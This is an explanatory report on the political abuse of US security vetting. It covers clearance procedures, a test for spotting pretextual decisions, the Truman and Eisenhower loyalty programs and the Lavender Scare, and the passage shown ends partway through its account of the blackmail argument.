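# Political abuse of loyalty and security vetting, from the Lavender Scare to clearance revocations and the vetting of people who control AI

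## How security vetting works and how to recognise its abuse

Security vetting is how a government investigates a person and decides whether to trust them with secrets or a sensitive post. In the United States, it often ends in a security clearance, a formal decision that someone may see classified information up to a stated level (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret). Governments vet people because locks and passwords do little to stop an employee who already has authorised access.

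The United States began screening its civil servants for loyalty in 1947. Since then, officials there and in other countries have also used vetting to remove gay employees, suspected leftists and political opponents. Such uses count as political abuse when the stated security reason does not explain the decision. The same problem may soon arise in AI. A handful of companies build AI models that could matter to a country's security, and anyone who vets the people in control of those models will risk choosing people for their allegiance to a leader instead of people who keep the rules.

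To judge whether a security reason explains a decision, people have to know how officials ordinarily make one. The American system is a convenient place to start because its officials publish their criteria.

### From sponsorship to decision

A person can apply for a security clearance only if a federal agency or an approved contractor sponsors the application, according to USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained*, a guide for government contractors. The intelligence agencies start the clearance process only after making a conditional job offer, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Intelligence Community security clearance process*. National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101* says that a company cannot nominate itself for a clearance, and that its sponsor must show that a specific contract requires access to classified information.

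The agency rates the post before anyone examines the person. It enters the job's duties into software called the Position Designation Tool, which returns a level of risk and sensitivity, according to the second-quarter edition of the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that runs vetting reform. The rating puts the post in one of three tiers. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by Congress's watchdog agency, GAO, lists these as low, moderate (including Secret clearances) and high (Top Secret).

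The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire, which for most people is still Standard Form 86. About 80% of workers undergoing vetting start work before it is finished, on a preliminary determination, according to the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). This preliminary decision is based on clean forms, fingerprints and a few quick checks. The 80% figure covers all federal vetting, including clearances, and only about half of agencies had submitted data.

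The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, carries out about 95% of the government's background investigations. A former CIA official explains in Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust* that investigators may look at employment, finances, foreign contacts, travel, criminal conduct and drug use, and interview employers, neighbours, friends and relatives. Some intelligence agencies add a polygraph or a psychological examination. Software does a growing share of the screening. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), a DCSA official says the agency is trying to use AI "to make these little tiny decisions" and then pass the result to a human.

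The decision itself, called adjudication, follows ODNI's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the document's official name is Security Executive Agent Directive 4, or SEAD 4. It contains thirteen guidelines:

- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference
- sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions and criminal conduct
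- handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology

Each guideline states a security concern, then lists conditions that may disqualify someone and conditions that reduce the concern. Living with a foreign citizen, for instance, counts against an applicant only if the relationship creates a heightened risk of pressure or manipulation. The adjudicator weighs these conditions under what ODNI calls the whole-person concept, by considering how serious and recent the conduct was, the person's age at the time, whether they acted voluntarily and why, whether anyone could use the matter to coerce them, and whether the conduct is likely to happen again.

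An adjudicator may grant a clearance only when doing so is "clearly consistent" with national security, and must resolve any doubt against the applicant. The adjudicator can also approve a clearance with a warning about future conduct, or recommend approval with a recorded exception when the agency can manage a specific risk. Someone who loses a clearance must get at least the review proceedings provided by a 1995 executive order, but the directive creates no right enforceable against the government.

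Agencies continue to check people after clearing them. They used to reinvestigate them at fixed intervals, but DCSA retired these periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026, as the Performance Accountability Council announced in its third-quarter edition. Under continuous vetting, which replaced them, computers keep checking cleared people's records and raise an alert when something turns up. According to *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz 2026), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, alerts that needed review rose from roughly 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal year 2025. At that volume, officials have some choice about whom to pursue first.

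### Who holds the power, and over how many people

The president holds the main power to decide who sees classified information, and exercises it by executive order and delegates it. The Director of National Intelligence sets clearance policy. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, sets policy for posts outside national security. More than 100 departments and agencies take part, and the agency that decides a case remains responsible for the result. Judges mostly decline to second-guess the agency's decision, a rule that the National Law Review traces to a 1988 Supreme Court case.

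Some of the people with the greatest access never go through the process. ODNI's directive does not cover the president, the vice president, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices or federal judges appointed by a president. It also does not cover certain White House staff unless the president directs otherwise, so he partly controls whether his closest aides undergo ordinary vetting.

It is hard to say how many people hold clearances. ODNI counted 4,917,751 in October 2012, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*, and 4,249,053 in October 2015, according to ExecutiveGov. ODNI withheld the split between employees and contractors from its next annual report, and the Project On Government Oversight's *Government Security Clearances Continue to Drop* objected to the omission. The newest total, 3.7 million at the end of fiscal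 year 2023, comes second-hand from the *Security Clearance Guide 2026*, published on a recruitment site, which credits it to a 2024 ODNI report. These totals also overstate how many people read classified information. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) explains that a clearance makes someone eligible for access but does not by itself grant it.

Waiting times depend heavily on whom one counts.

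| What the figure covers | Top Secret | Secret | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies, whole process, fastest 90% of cases, January to March 2026 | 148 days | 85 days | Performance Accountability Council |
| Target for that measure | 75 days | 40 days | Performance Accountability Council |
| DCSA investigation phase only, every case, April to June 2026 | 82 days | 57 days | Performance Accountability Council |

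Contractors wait longer. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site, put their latest figures at 243 days for Top Secret and 197 for Secret, with adjudication taking more of that time than the investigation. According to ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026), the government-wide averages include so many military recruits that they don't reflect contractors' waits well. GAO found that 86% of a sample of ODNI's timeliness data from fiscal year 2024 was inaccurate, and that much of the data Congress and the public received from 2020 to 2024 understated the wait. Delays can make abuse easier because they give every new administration a respectable reason to let people in before anyone has checked them.

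### Loyalty, suitability and security risk

Security vetting covers loyalty, suitability and security risk, which people often confuse. Loyalty is whether a person is faithful to the state. Suitability is whether a person's character and conduct fit them for government employment at all. Security risk is whether a person is likely to endanger secrets for any reason, including reasons unrelated to loyalty. A patriotic clerk with heavy gambling debts, for example, may be a security risk but still do well in a job that involves no secrets.

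Mondaq's *What OPM's Suitability Changes Mean for Federal Employees* describes suitability as an evaluation of character and conduct, separate from any assessment of whether someone can do the job. Until recently, it mainly affected people being hired. According to OPM's *Implementation Guide Final Rule on Suitability and Fitness* (2026), a rule in force since 30 July 2026 also lets OPM make final suitability decisions about current employees based on their conduct after joining. The ten suitability factors include criminal conduct, dishonesty, failure to meet obligations such as filing taxes on time, and refusal to honour nondisclosure obligations, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's New Rule Expands Grounds To Fire Federal Workers*.

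OPM's director, Scott Kupor, says the rule closes a gap because the government had stronger tools to keep out someone with serious misconduct than to deal with the same misconduct in an employee. Critics quoted in that report see the rule as a significant expansion of executive power over career civil servants. A day after the rule took effect, *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals* (Wagner, 2026) reported that OPM was also taking over several types of employee appeal from the Merit Systems Protection Board.

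Loyalty is still part of the clearance decision. ODNI's directive requires people to be "unquestionably loyal to the United States", but it also states that there is "no positive test for allegiance", only negative indicators such as involvement in sabotage, espionage or terrorism, or sympathy with people who commit them. The required allegiance is to the country, and the guideline does not mention a president or a party.

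Merging the questions does harm because each calls for different evidence. Counting doubt against the applicant makes some sense for a debt or a foreign bank account, where investigators can establish the facts and the applicant can fix the problem. Doubt about loyalty is easy to raise and almost impossible to dispel. An official who labels a critic's opinions a "security risk" can therefore use the strict rule without producing the kind of fact it was meant for.

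### A working test for political abuse

Each part of the following test describes a warning sign. A decision fails a part when the description fits it.

1. The criterion has no shown link to the risk.
2. Someone named the target before any review, or officials skipped the ordinary process.
3. Officials treat the same conduct differently according to allegiance.

The word "shown" in the first part matters because it is easy to invent a story connecting almost any trait to espionage. For debt, the story is concrete (a creditor demands payment and a foreign service offers to pay), and investigators can look for signs of it. Someone who proposes a criterion should be able to say what people with that trait are supposed to do, and give evidence that they do it more often than others. This requirement should not be absolute, because adjudication is ultimately what ODNI calls an "overall common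 sense judgment", and a rule that excluded every criterion without good statistics might exclude some sensible ones.

An ordinary case starts with an application or an alert and ends with a decision about a person. When officials decide first and look for reasons afterwards, something has probably gone wrong. There are innocent exceptions, as when an agency suspends someone's access while it looks into an alarming report, or a new administration needs interim access for its aides. The important questions in these cases are whether a review follows and how soon.

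Equal treatment is the hardest part to check from outside, because checking it requires comparing similar cases and the agencies hold the files. But the directive requires them to record their decisions and any exceptions in central databases, so an inspector with access could make the comparison. The directive bans discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex, national origin, disability and sexual orientation, but does not list political affiliation.

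In an invented case, Ruth Calder, a supply analyst at a defence agency who holds a Top Secret clearance, has fallen $60,000 behind on her debts. An automated credit check raises an alert. An investigator confirms the figure, and an adjudicator gives Calder written reasons, hears her reply and revokes her clearance under the financial guideline. No senior official has ever mentioned her name. The decision passes the first two parts of the test because debt has a recognised link to bribery and the process followed its normal order.

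Then an inspector reviews the office's files for the same two years and finds four other analysts with similar debts who all kept their clearances with a warning. Calder had campaigned for the opposition at the last election and the other four had not, so the decision appears to fail the third part.

It is too early to call this abuse. The guidelines tell adjudicators to consider whether a person reported the problem voluntarily and answered questions truthfully. If the four analysts came forward and Calder hid her debts, their conduct differed from hers and the cases no longer show unequal treatment. If she reported hers just as promptly, the debts explain why the office looked at her but not why she lost her clearance when the others kept theirs. Politics then becomes the leading explanation, though four cases are few, and an unusually harsh adjudicator could have produced the same pattern.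 Either way, the modest remedy is to give Calder the warning that the others got, and she still has to deal with her debts.

If the office had opened her file because of her campaigning and only then found the debts, the second part would have shown this, but only if someone had left evidence of that reason. An official who picks one alert out of 100,000 does not have to record why.

The test also has a limit that better records would not remove, because a president may have a real security reason and a political motive at once. Suppose a former official has attacked the president on television for a year and has also kept classified papers at home. Revoking that person's clearance both protects secrets and punishes a critic. Judging the motive requires knowing whether an ally with the same papers at home would have lost a clearance too. For a prominent target there may be no such ally to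 compare, and courts seldom help because, as the National Law Review notes, ruling on a claim of pretext usually means judging the security decision itself. In such a case the test can establish that the stated reason was good enough to support the decision, but not that it was why the president acted.

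## Deciding whom to screen and how much doubt is enough: the US loyalty programs of 1947 to 1956

President Harry Truman's order of 21 March 1947, reproduced in the Truman Library's *Executive Order 9835*, created a loyalty program that required a loyalty investigation of every person entering civilian employment in the executive branch and a check of everyone already there. It applied whether or not a job gave access to secrets, "from an agricultural department janitor to the secretary of state", in the words of History News Network's *The Attorney General's List of Subversive Organizations*. Ruth Calder's invented case, by contrast, began with an alert about one analyst who handled secrets.

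Attorney General Tom Clark gave the commission that designed the program the argument for screening so widely. He said the government employed only about two dozen Communists, but that even one disloyal person was a serious threat, according to Goldstein's *Prelude to McCarthyism* (2006). Truman had announced the commission two weeks after the Republicans won both houses of Congress on a promise to remove Communists from the government. Three weeks before signing the order, he wrote privately that the country was "perfectly safe so far as Communism is concerned". Truman probably had both security and political reasons for the program.

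### One clerk's passage through the program

A Philadelphia postal clerk named Jason went through every stage. He had joined the Post Office in 1923 and become a national officer of a postal labour organisation in 1945. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out his history in *Jason v. Summerfield, Postmaster General* (1954).

The first stage, and for most people the only one, was a name check. Each agency sent the FBI the names of all its employees, and the FBI compared them with its fingerprint records and its files on subversion. New recruits faced a wider search that covered police files, schools, former employers and the files of the House Committee on Un-American Activities.

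If derogatory information turned up, investigators carried out a full field investigation of the person. In April 1952 Truman acknowledged, in a document held by the Truman Library, that the FBI opened these investigations on derogatory allegations "whether or not true".

The results went to a loyalty board of at least three people from the employee's own department. At the State Department, a panel of three read the FBI's report and could clear someone on the file alone, according to the department's Office of the Historian. Otherwise the employee received written charges and could bring a lawyer and witnesses to a hearing, though the FBI could withhold its informants' names. An employee who lost could appeal to the head of the agency and then to the Loyalty Review Board, a central body in the Civil Service Commission whose recommendations were advisory.

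Jason received ten charges in 1948, based on information that he was "affiliated or sympathetic with" a group that the attorney general had designated as subversive. His department's board found against him in September 1949, and the Postmaster General agreed. But in November 1950 the Loyalty Review Board recommended that he keep his job, and the Postmaster General accepted the recommendation.

### The Attorney General's list

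Truman's order required the attorney general to name organisations he considered totalitarian, fascist, communist or subversive, as well as those that favoured using violence to deny others their rights or changing the form of government by unconstitutional means. A loyalty board could then count "membership in, affiliation with or sympathetic association with" any of them as evidence of disloyalty.

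Nobody defined "sympathetic association", and in practice it could include going to a meeting. The order counted association with spies and saboteurs only if it was knowing. The clause on listed groups had no such limit, so it also covered people who joined a group without realising who ran it.

The Justice Department compiled the list in a hurry. According to Goldstein, 33 lawyers worked on it for six weeks in the autumn of 1947, and the department had considered 449 organisations by December. It adopted an entire wartime list without reviewing it, although its files on many of the fascist groups were incomplete or missing. It never settled on criteria for listing an organisation. Two officials who proposed some wrote that the criteria had to cover activity that often resides "in the operation of the mind".

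The groups got no hearing. FBI Director J. Edgar Hoover had warned Clark that hearings would bring lawsuits and endless argument. Clark conceded in 1961 that perhaps the department should have heard the groups first.

The Attorney General's first published list named about 90 groups, and the total eventually reached almost 300. Many were already defunct when they were listed (Schrecker, 1994, *The Attorney General's List of Totalitarian, Fascist, Communist, Subversive, and Other organizations*). State governments, defence contractors and even hotels adopted the list for their own purposes.

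There were good reasons to have a list. About 150 loyalty boards needed common guidance, and Eleanor Roosevelt and the American Civil Liberties Union both wanted the government to publish it so that people would know which groups to avoid. Truman also denied that membership in a listed group meant automatic dismissal (*Statement by the President on the Government's Employee Loyalty Program*, Teaching American History). The Communist Party itself had a real link to espionage, because Soviet intelligence recruited agents among its members. The link was much weaker for someone who had once given money to a refugee charity with Communists on its committee.

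One such charity was among the groups that sued. Clark had listed it without notice or a hearing, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Joint Anti-Fascist Refugee Committee v. McGrath* (1951), which let the groups challenge their listing. The decision did little for employees, who still could not contest a group's place on the list or prove that their own association with it was innocent, as Rackow notes in *The Federal Loyalty Program* (1961).

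### How much doubt was enough

The standard for removing someone changed twice in six years. Truman rewrote it in April 1951, during the Korean War (Truman Library, *Executive Order 10241*). Eisenhower replaced the whole program two years later (Eisenhower 1953, *Executive Order 10450*).

| Year | Wording of the standard | What would justify removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | "reasonable grounds" for belief that the person "is disloyal" | A belief that the person is disloyal now |
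| 1951 | "a reasonable doubt as to the loyalty of the person involved" | An unresolved doubt |
| 1953 | employment must be "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security" | Failure to show that keeping the person is safe |

Suppose a clerk joined a listed group in 1938 and says he left when he found out who ran it. To dismiss him under the 1947 wording, the board had to conclude that he was disloyal at the time of the hearing, which an old membership would rarely prove. Under the 1951 wording, the same membership could get him dismissed if he could not show why he left. The D.C. Circuit similarly said that evidence too weak to create a belief that someone was disloyal could still create a doubt about his loyalty.

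None of these orders formally assigned a burden of proof, but the encyclopedia entry *Executive Orders 9835 and 10450 (1947, 1953)* is right that the 1951 change shifted it to the employee in practice, since gaps in the evidence now counted against him. The government had already used "reasonable doubt" throughout the Second World War, so the 1947 standard was unusually lenient.

Eisenhower's order went further by making loyalty only one of many concerns. An agency could also consider dishonesty, heavy drinking, drug addiction, serious mental illness, "sexual perversion" or anything that might expose a person to pressure. A later version, in Who Built America?'s *Executive Order 10450*, added refusal to testify to Congress on grounds of self-incrimination. In 1953 the words "clearly consistent" governed whether a person could hold any federal job, while today's clearance rules still use them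 but for access to secrets.

The 1953 order was an improvement in one respect, because it matched the depth of the investigation to the harm that someone in the post could do, roughly as the Position Designation Tool does now. Agencies labelled some posts "sensitive" and kept the most expensive checks mainly for them. A full field investigation cost about $230, against $5 for a routine check that found nothing, according to a Civil Service Commission report in the National Security Council's *Security Requirements for Government Employment* (1954). But the order did not make the power to dismiss depend on the post in the same way. A 1950 law had let the heads of eleven sensitive agencies suspend people summarily, and Eisenhower extended this power to every agency. He also closed the Loyalty Review Board, which left employees with no appeal outside their own agency.

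### Trying the same people again

In May 1951, a few weeks after Truman changed the standard, the Loyalty Review Board ordered departments to rehear cases in which an employee had won on appeal. About 9,300 people fell into the categories it was considering for further review. Jason was one of them. In January 1952 his department sent him the same ten charges, and this time he lost at every level. The Post Office removed him on 10 April 1953.

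The D.C. Circuit upheld the removal. It reasoned that nobody has a right to federal employment, that administrative decisions don't bind the government as court judgments do, and that the president may change the standard. The dissent objected that only a board memorandum, not the president's order, had authorised the repeat trials. It also said that such trials harmed the employees, unsettled their colleagues and made public service less attractive.

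The charges against Jason had not changed, so his second trial is hard to call a correction of a mistake, though a stricter rule at least explains the result. That explanation doesn't work for Dr Peters, a Public Health Service physician whose case Rackow describes, because agency boards cleared him under both the 1947 standard and the stricter 1951 one. The Loyalty Review Board then reopened his case on its own initiative and found against him. John Service, a diplomat whom the State Department had cleared repeatedly, lost his post in much the same way. The Supreme Court eventually overturned both dismissals, on the narrow ground that officials had broken their own procedural rules.

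Eisenhower's order then required agencies to review everyone who had undergone a full investigation under Truman's program, and to decide again any case judged under a weaker standard. The Justice Department supplied a list of 17,816 names. An employee with a thick file now had to be cleared at every review, because a single adverse decision was enough for dismissal.

### What the programs found

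The federal government employed about 1.79 million people when the name checks began. By the end of April 1951, it had dismissed 308 employees for disloyalty, and another 3,103 had resigned while under investigation, according to *Loyalty Boards in U.S* (1951), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. For 1947 to 1956, the encyclopedia entry gives about 2,700 dismissals and 12,000 resignations. Those totals combine two programs with different standards, so they aren't a count of disloyal people.

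The resignations are hard to interpret. Some people may have left because they had something to hide. Others may have been unable to pay a lawyer, or unwilling to spend two years defending themselves, as Jason did. The Civil Service Commission observed that many employees resigned when they learned of derogatory information, but this fits either explanation.

Seth Richardson, the Loyalty Review Board's chairman, told a Senate subcommittee in 1950 that the program's investigations had not found a single case of espionage. Clark's estimate of two dozen Communists in the government suggests why. Even if the FBI had fully investigated all of them, they would have made up only about one in 740 of the 17,816 people on the Justice Department's list. His estimate may have been far too low, but even with ten times as many, more than 98% of the people under investigation would not have been Communists,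 and most Communists were not spies.

### The "security" separations of 1953 and 1954

The Republicans had campaigned in 1952 on the claim that Truman was soft on Communism, and the new administration wanted results. In October 1953 the White House announced that 1,456 employees had left under the new program. In January 1954 Eisenhower told Congress the number was more than 2,200, and in the next paragraph of his speech he discussed the Communist Party. By October the Civil Service Commission's total was 6,926.

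Reporters asked how many of these people were Communists. The administration at first replied that it couldn't break the figures down, then published a partial breakdown, which the Commission also sent to the National Security Council in confidence. It covered 2,486 people who had left between late May and the end of December 1953:

- Agencies had dismissed 1,086 people, only 33 of them after a hearing, and 1,400 had resigned.
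- The files of 429 contained "subversive" information, by Rackow's account; the Commission's confidential report gives 492.
- The files of 636 recorded criminal convictions, 207 contained information about "sex perversion", and 1,455 contained something else. One person could appear in several categories.

So about four in five had no subversive information in their files. Having such information on file also did not mean that an agency had removed the person for disloyalty. Philip Young, the Commission's chairman, could not tell senators how many of the 429 had been dismissed, or whether any were Communists. In a later total of 8,008 separations, 5,912 were unrelated to loyalty, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Civil Service Reports on Impact of Federal Loyalty Program*.

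The administration could reasonably defend the broader category, because Eisenhower's order openly covered security risks as well as disloyalty. The Commission also had trouble collecting figures from offices around the world, and it removed from the figures the transfers between agencies that it could identify.

But many of the jobs did not involve secrets. The Commission told the National Security Council it was unclear whether a kitchen helper removed from a veterans' hospital, or an animal attendant removed from the National Zoo, was a security risk. It told agencies to count such cases anyway. A draft of its reporting form separated security dismissals from the rest, but the final version did not. The Air Force's chief security officer told reporters he would bet that as many as 95% of his service's cases were ordinary unsuitability.

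Rackow concludes that officials deliberately padded the figures. The confidential report shows a good deal of honest confusion, so it does not prove intent. But it shows that the Commission knew about the problem while Attorney General Herbert Brownell and other leading Republicans were citing the totals as if they measured Communist infiltration.

### Soviet espionage and what uncovered it

Despite these numbers, Soviet intelligence had sources in the US government. In a secret project called Venona, American codebreakers began working in 1943 on telegrams between Soviet intelligence officers and Moscow, and by the end of 1946 they could read parts of the messages. The government published the decrypts in 1995. The historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr counted about 350 people in the United States with covert ties to Soviet intelligence, but could name only about half. Some had worked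 in the State Department, the Treasury and the wartime intelligence service. Scholars still argue over particular identifications, but few now doubt that the espionage was extensive.

The main leads on Soviet espionage came from the Venona decrypts and from two former Soviet couriers, Whittaker Chambers and Elizabeth Bentley, who told the FBI whom they had worked with. Mass screening did not uncover it. Venona led the FBI to Judith Coplon, a Justice Department analyst who was arrested in 1949 while with a Soviet official. She was already a government employee when the name checks began, and they had not exposed her. A name check can find only what is already in the files, and a careful spy would avoid the meetings and memberships that put people there.

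This comparison is a little unfair to the program, because much of the spying happened during the war and several of the best-known suspects had left the government before Truman signed his order. Screening may also have deterred people from spying or from applying for government jobs, though nobody can count how many. Perhaps the best argument for the program is that it let agencies move suspected spies away from secrets without having to convict them. The government could not use the decrypts in court without revealing that it was reading Soviet telegrams, and even Coplon never went to prison, because appeals courts faulted the FBI's methods. This is a strong argument for removing people from sensitive posts when counterintelligence officers have a lead, but it gives little support to checking every janitor and postal clerk.

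### Cole v. Young

In 1956 the Supreme Court considered dismissals from ordinary posts in the case of Cole, a military veteran who worked for the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. In November 1953 the department suspended him without pay for associating closely with people "reliably reported to be Communists" and attending meetings of a listed group. He declined to answer the charges, and the department dismissed him without finding that anyone in his job could harm national security. When he tried to use his legal right to appeal as a veteran, the Civil Service Commission told him that the 1950 law overrode it.

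The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Cole. It held that the 1950 law allowed summary dismissal only from jobs in which an employee could harm national security, and that Eisenhower's order had wrongly treated doubts about loyalty as sufficient grounds for it in any job.

Clark, who by then sat on the Court, dissented. He argued that nobody can know in advance which jobs are sensitive, and that a janitor might be as well placed to do harm as the most senior person in the building. His point about janitors was reasonable, since they often have keys, but the ruling let agencies designate a janitor's post as sensitive if they could justify it.

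After the Court's ruling, an agency could still try to remove a kitchen helper for disloyalty, but it had to follow the ordinary procedures, including any right of appeal the employee already had. A reasonable doubt about loyalty had been a recognised cause for dismissal under ordinary personnel law since 1942, according to the opinion published by Counsel Stack.

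## Choosing the criteria: the exclusion of gay employees known as the Lavender Scare

Truman's loyalty boards looked at what employees believed and whom they associated with. In the same years, the government also removed gay and lesbian employees, usually without doubting their loyalty. The security reason was that a foreign agent who discovered an employee's homosexuality could threaten to reveal it unless the employee handed over secrets. According to Rainbow History Project's *The Lavender Scare*, the government enforced these policies for over 20 years, and their usual name, the Lavender Scare, comes from a 2004 book by the historian David K. Johnson.

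Like the argument about debt, the blackmail argument includes an explanation of how a specific trait could lead to espionage, so people can check it against the evidence.

### From one department to the whole government

*These People Are Frightened to Death* (Adkins, 2016) traces the removal of gay employees to a clause that Congress attached to the State Department's 1946 budget. The clause gave the secretary of state broad discretion to dismiss employees for national security. The department tightened its checks and began the removals with little publicity.

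That changed in February 1950, when Senator Joseph McCarthy claimed that the department employed 205 known Communists. Two of the cases he then described to the Senate concerned homosexuality, and he suggested that such men's "peculiar mental twists" made them easy for Communists to recruit. About a week later John Peurifoy, a deputy under secretary of state, told senators that the department had ousted 91 homosexual employees as security risks. Peurifoy may have hoped to show that the department was dealing with its security problems, but his disclosure caused an uproar.

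The dispute quickly became partisan. Senator Millard Tydings, the Democrat investigating McCarthy's charges, asked Republicans to stop "heckling about homosexuals" so he could look for Communists, according to newspaper reports collected in OutHistory's *U.S. Government Versus Homosexuals*. New York's Republican governor, Thomas Dewey, accused the Truman administration of tolerating spies, traitors and sex offenders.

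Senators Kenneth Wherry, a Republican, and Lister Hill, a Democrat, held the first inquiry that spring. Roy Blick, who ran the Washington police vice squad, told them that 5,000 homosexuals lived in the city and about 3,700 of them worked for the federal government. Adkins calls these figures highly speculative, but newspapers reported them widely. Blick also claimed that 90 to 100 people had recently resigned. Wherry reasoned that if such a small inquiry could remove 100 people, a large one would remove many more.

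The Senate approved the larger inquiry in June 1950 and gave it to a subcommittee under Clyde Hoey, a Democrat. Truman had already closed personnel files to Congress. He met James Webb, a senior State Department official, on 22 June to settle "a proper basis for cooperation", according to NASA (2022), which investigated Webb's role because he later ran the agency. Without the files, the subcommittee dropped its plan for a central index of names. It sent questionnaires to the military and 53 civilian agencies, and heard testimony in closed session from intelligence officers, police, judges and doctors, but not from any gay men or lesbians.

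Most but not all agencies opposed employing gay people. Howard Colvin, acting head of the federal mediation service, wrote that a gay employee was not necessarily a bad security risk and that each case should be decided on its merits. George Raines, a psychiatrist who said he had known a thousand well-adjusted gay men and lesbians, warned that his profession had a distorted picture because "only sick people go to a doctor". The police also had a distorted picture, because they mostly met gay men as suspects or victims of extortion.

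The committee published its findings that December as the U.S. Senate's *Employment of Homosexuals and Other Sex Perverts in Government* (1950). It concluded that gay people were "generally unsuitable" for government work and posed security risks. Francis Flanagan, the committee's chief counsel, wrote the text. Adkins found that Flanagan largely ignored the doctors' caveats and dismissed the more tolerant officials as unrealistic. Agencies used the report in their security manuals for years, and the government sent copies to foreign intelligence services.

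The Civil Service Commission had long treated homosexuality as immoral conduct that justified dismissal. The "sexual perversion" clause in Eisenhower's order of April 1953 made this existing rule against gay employees a matter of national security, and many contractors adopted the rule too.

### How officials made a case

Many cases began with the police. The U.S. Park Police started a campaign against gay men in Washington's parks in 1947. By February 1950 its officers had stopped 700 men and arrested 200, according to Mental Floss' *The Lavender Scare*, which draws on Johnson's book. They took fingerprints and photographs for a "pervert file". The typical detainee was a 25-year-old government clerk.

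At first, a man who was arrested usually kept his job. He could pay $25 at the police station and go home without appearing in court, and his employer seldom heard about it. In the roughly three years before April 1950, Washington police arrested 1,209 people on such charges, and 457 of them said they worked for the government.

Under pressure from Congress, officials then began passing arrest records to federal personnel offices. The FBI obtained the capital's arrest records and sent them to the Civil Service Commission and other agencies. It also told police departments across the country to note federal employment on the fingerprint cards of people they arrested. The Commission reported each new arrest to the employing agency and later checked what the agency had done. Flanagan met the chief judge of Washington's municipal court, and the city's judges soon replaced the $25 payment with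 $300 in cash or a $500 bond, so that the men would have to appear in court.

The committee's staff also found cases themselves. An investigator named James Thomas discussed ten cases with the General Accounting Office, as GAO was then called. He then searched the committee's police files, found two more GAO employees and reported them.

People could also come under suspicion without an arrest. According to HeinOnline, a legal archive, investigators looked at whether employees were married and how they dressed and spoke, and officials encouraged staff to inform on colleagues. Employees could be dismissed just for associating with someone thought to be gay.

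Investigators then interviewed the employees, telling them that the Commission had information that they were homosexual and asking, "What comment would you care to make?" Federal Times reports that many employees had no lawyer at these interviews. The National Park Service's history of Eisenhower's order says investigators also questioned friends and relatives about intimate matters and intimidated some people into naming others who were gay. A single interview could therefore lead to several new cases.

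Civil service employees had a right to written charges, time to answer and a written decision. But an employee who contested the charges risked spreading the information he wanted to keep private. In the civilian cases the Hoey committee counted, 213 people resigned and 207 were dismissed.

Before 1950, resigning often protected a career. Most of the 91 people who left the State Department had given "personal reasons", and 23 of them found other federal jobs. The Commission then insisted that agencies report the true reason for every departure, and 22 of the 23 lost their new jobs. In the U.S. Senate report, the committee recommended considering an appeal board outside the employing agency because it thought dismissals were so serious, but Eisenhower's order did not create one.

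The committee's unpublished records include a few details about what happened to individuals. One man who lost his job had been supporting his sick parents, and another killed himself by jumping from a bridge.

### How many people lost their jobs

Nobody has an exact count. The published figures cover different periods and different groups.

| Number | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 420 | Civilian employees dismissed or resigned, January 1947 to October 1950 | U.S. Senate |
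| More than 600 | Civil servants fired by the end of 1950 | Rainbow History Project |
| More than 5,000 | Employees barred from public service | Federal Times |
| 7,000 to 10,000 | Federal employees fired or resigned during the whole period | National Park Service, on Eisenhower's order |
| 5,000 to tens of thousands | The range of historians' estimates | Adkins |

The two figures for 1950 are hard to reconcile. Part of the gap may exist because the Hoey committee left out most civilians who worked for the armed services, whose records it found too expensive to search. People also quote the committee's total of 4,954 cases, but 4,380 of these involved military personnel, and some of the civilian cases ended in acquittal or were still open.

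The larger estimates are uncertain because agencies hid the reason for many resignations and the "security" totals of 1953 and 1954 mixed gay employees with others. Nobody counted all the contractors' employees who lost their jobs. The Commission also rejected about 1,700 applicants between January 1947 and August 1950 because of a record of homosexuality, and others, fearing an investigation, did not apply.

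Civilian agencies handled about five cases a month before April 1950 and about 55 a month in the seven months after it. The committee attributed the increase to publicity, police records and pressure from Congress, and there is no reason to think that the risk of espionage rose elevenfold that spring.

### The blackmail argument

Some facts supported the argument that gay employees could be blackmailed. Homosexual acts were a crime throughout the United States, and a person who was exposed could lose their family, friends and career. Police told the Hoey committee that gangs already made a business of blackmailing gay men, often by impersonating police officers. Some victims had paid for years because they were afraid to report the crime.

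The committee reasoned that a spy could use the same threat to get documents. Milton Ladd, an assistant to the FBI's director, testified that Soviet intelligence had ordered its agents to collect details of officials' private lives and look for weaknesses. Gay people often met at the same bars and restaurants, so the committee thought a recruiter could find them easily. It said that the FBI, the CIA and the military intelligence services agreed completely that gay people were security risks.

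This argument could apply even to loyal gay employees. A patriotic person might give in to a threat, and a government may sensibly want to keep someone vulnerable to one away from its secrets. The policy would at least have matched the argument if officials had removed only people who had access to important secrets and were hiding something a foreign service could use.

But the risk of blackmail was no reason to dismiss a clerk who had no secrets to give away. To justify such dismissals, the committee made other claims, including that gay people were emotionally unstable, corrupted young colleagues and hired one another. Senator Karl Mundt argued that even a gay janitor was dangerous because he might bring in a friend who later became chief of a division. The committee gave no figures for how often such things happened.

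### The evidence for and against it

The Hoey committee named only one blackmail victim, an Austrian officer from before the First World War. In its account, Russian agents trapped "Captain Raedl", the head of Austrian counterintelligence, in a homosexual act and threatened to expose him. He gave them his country's war plans, and his government discovered the treason shortly after the war began. TIME's *Object Lesson* told much the same story.

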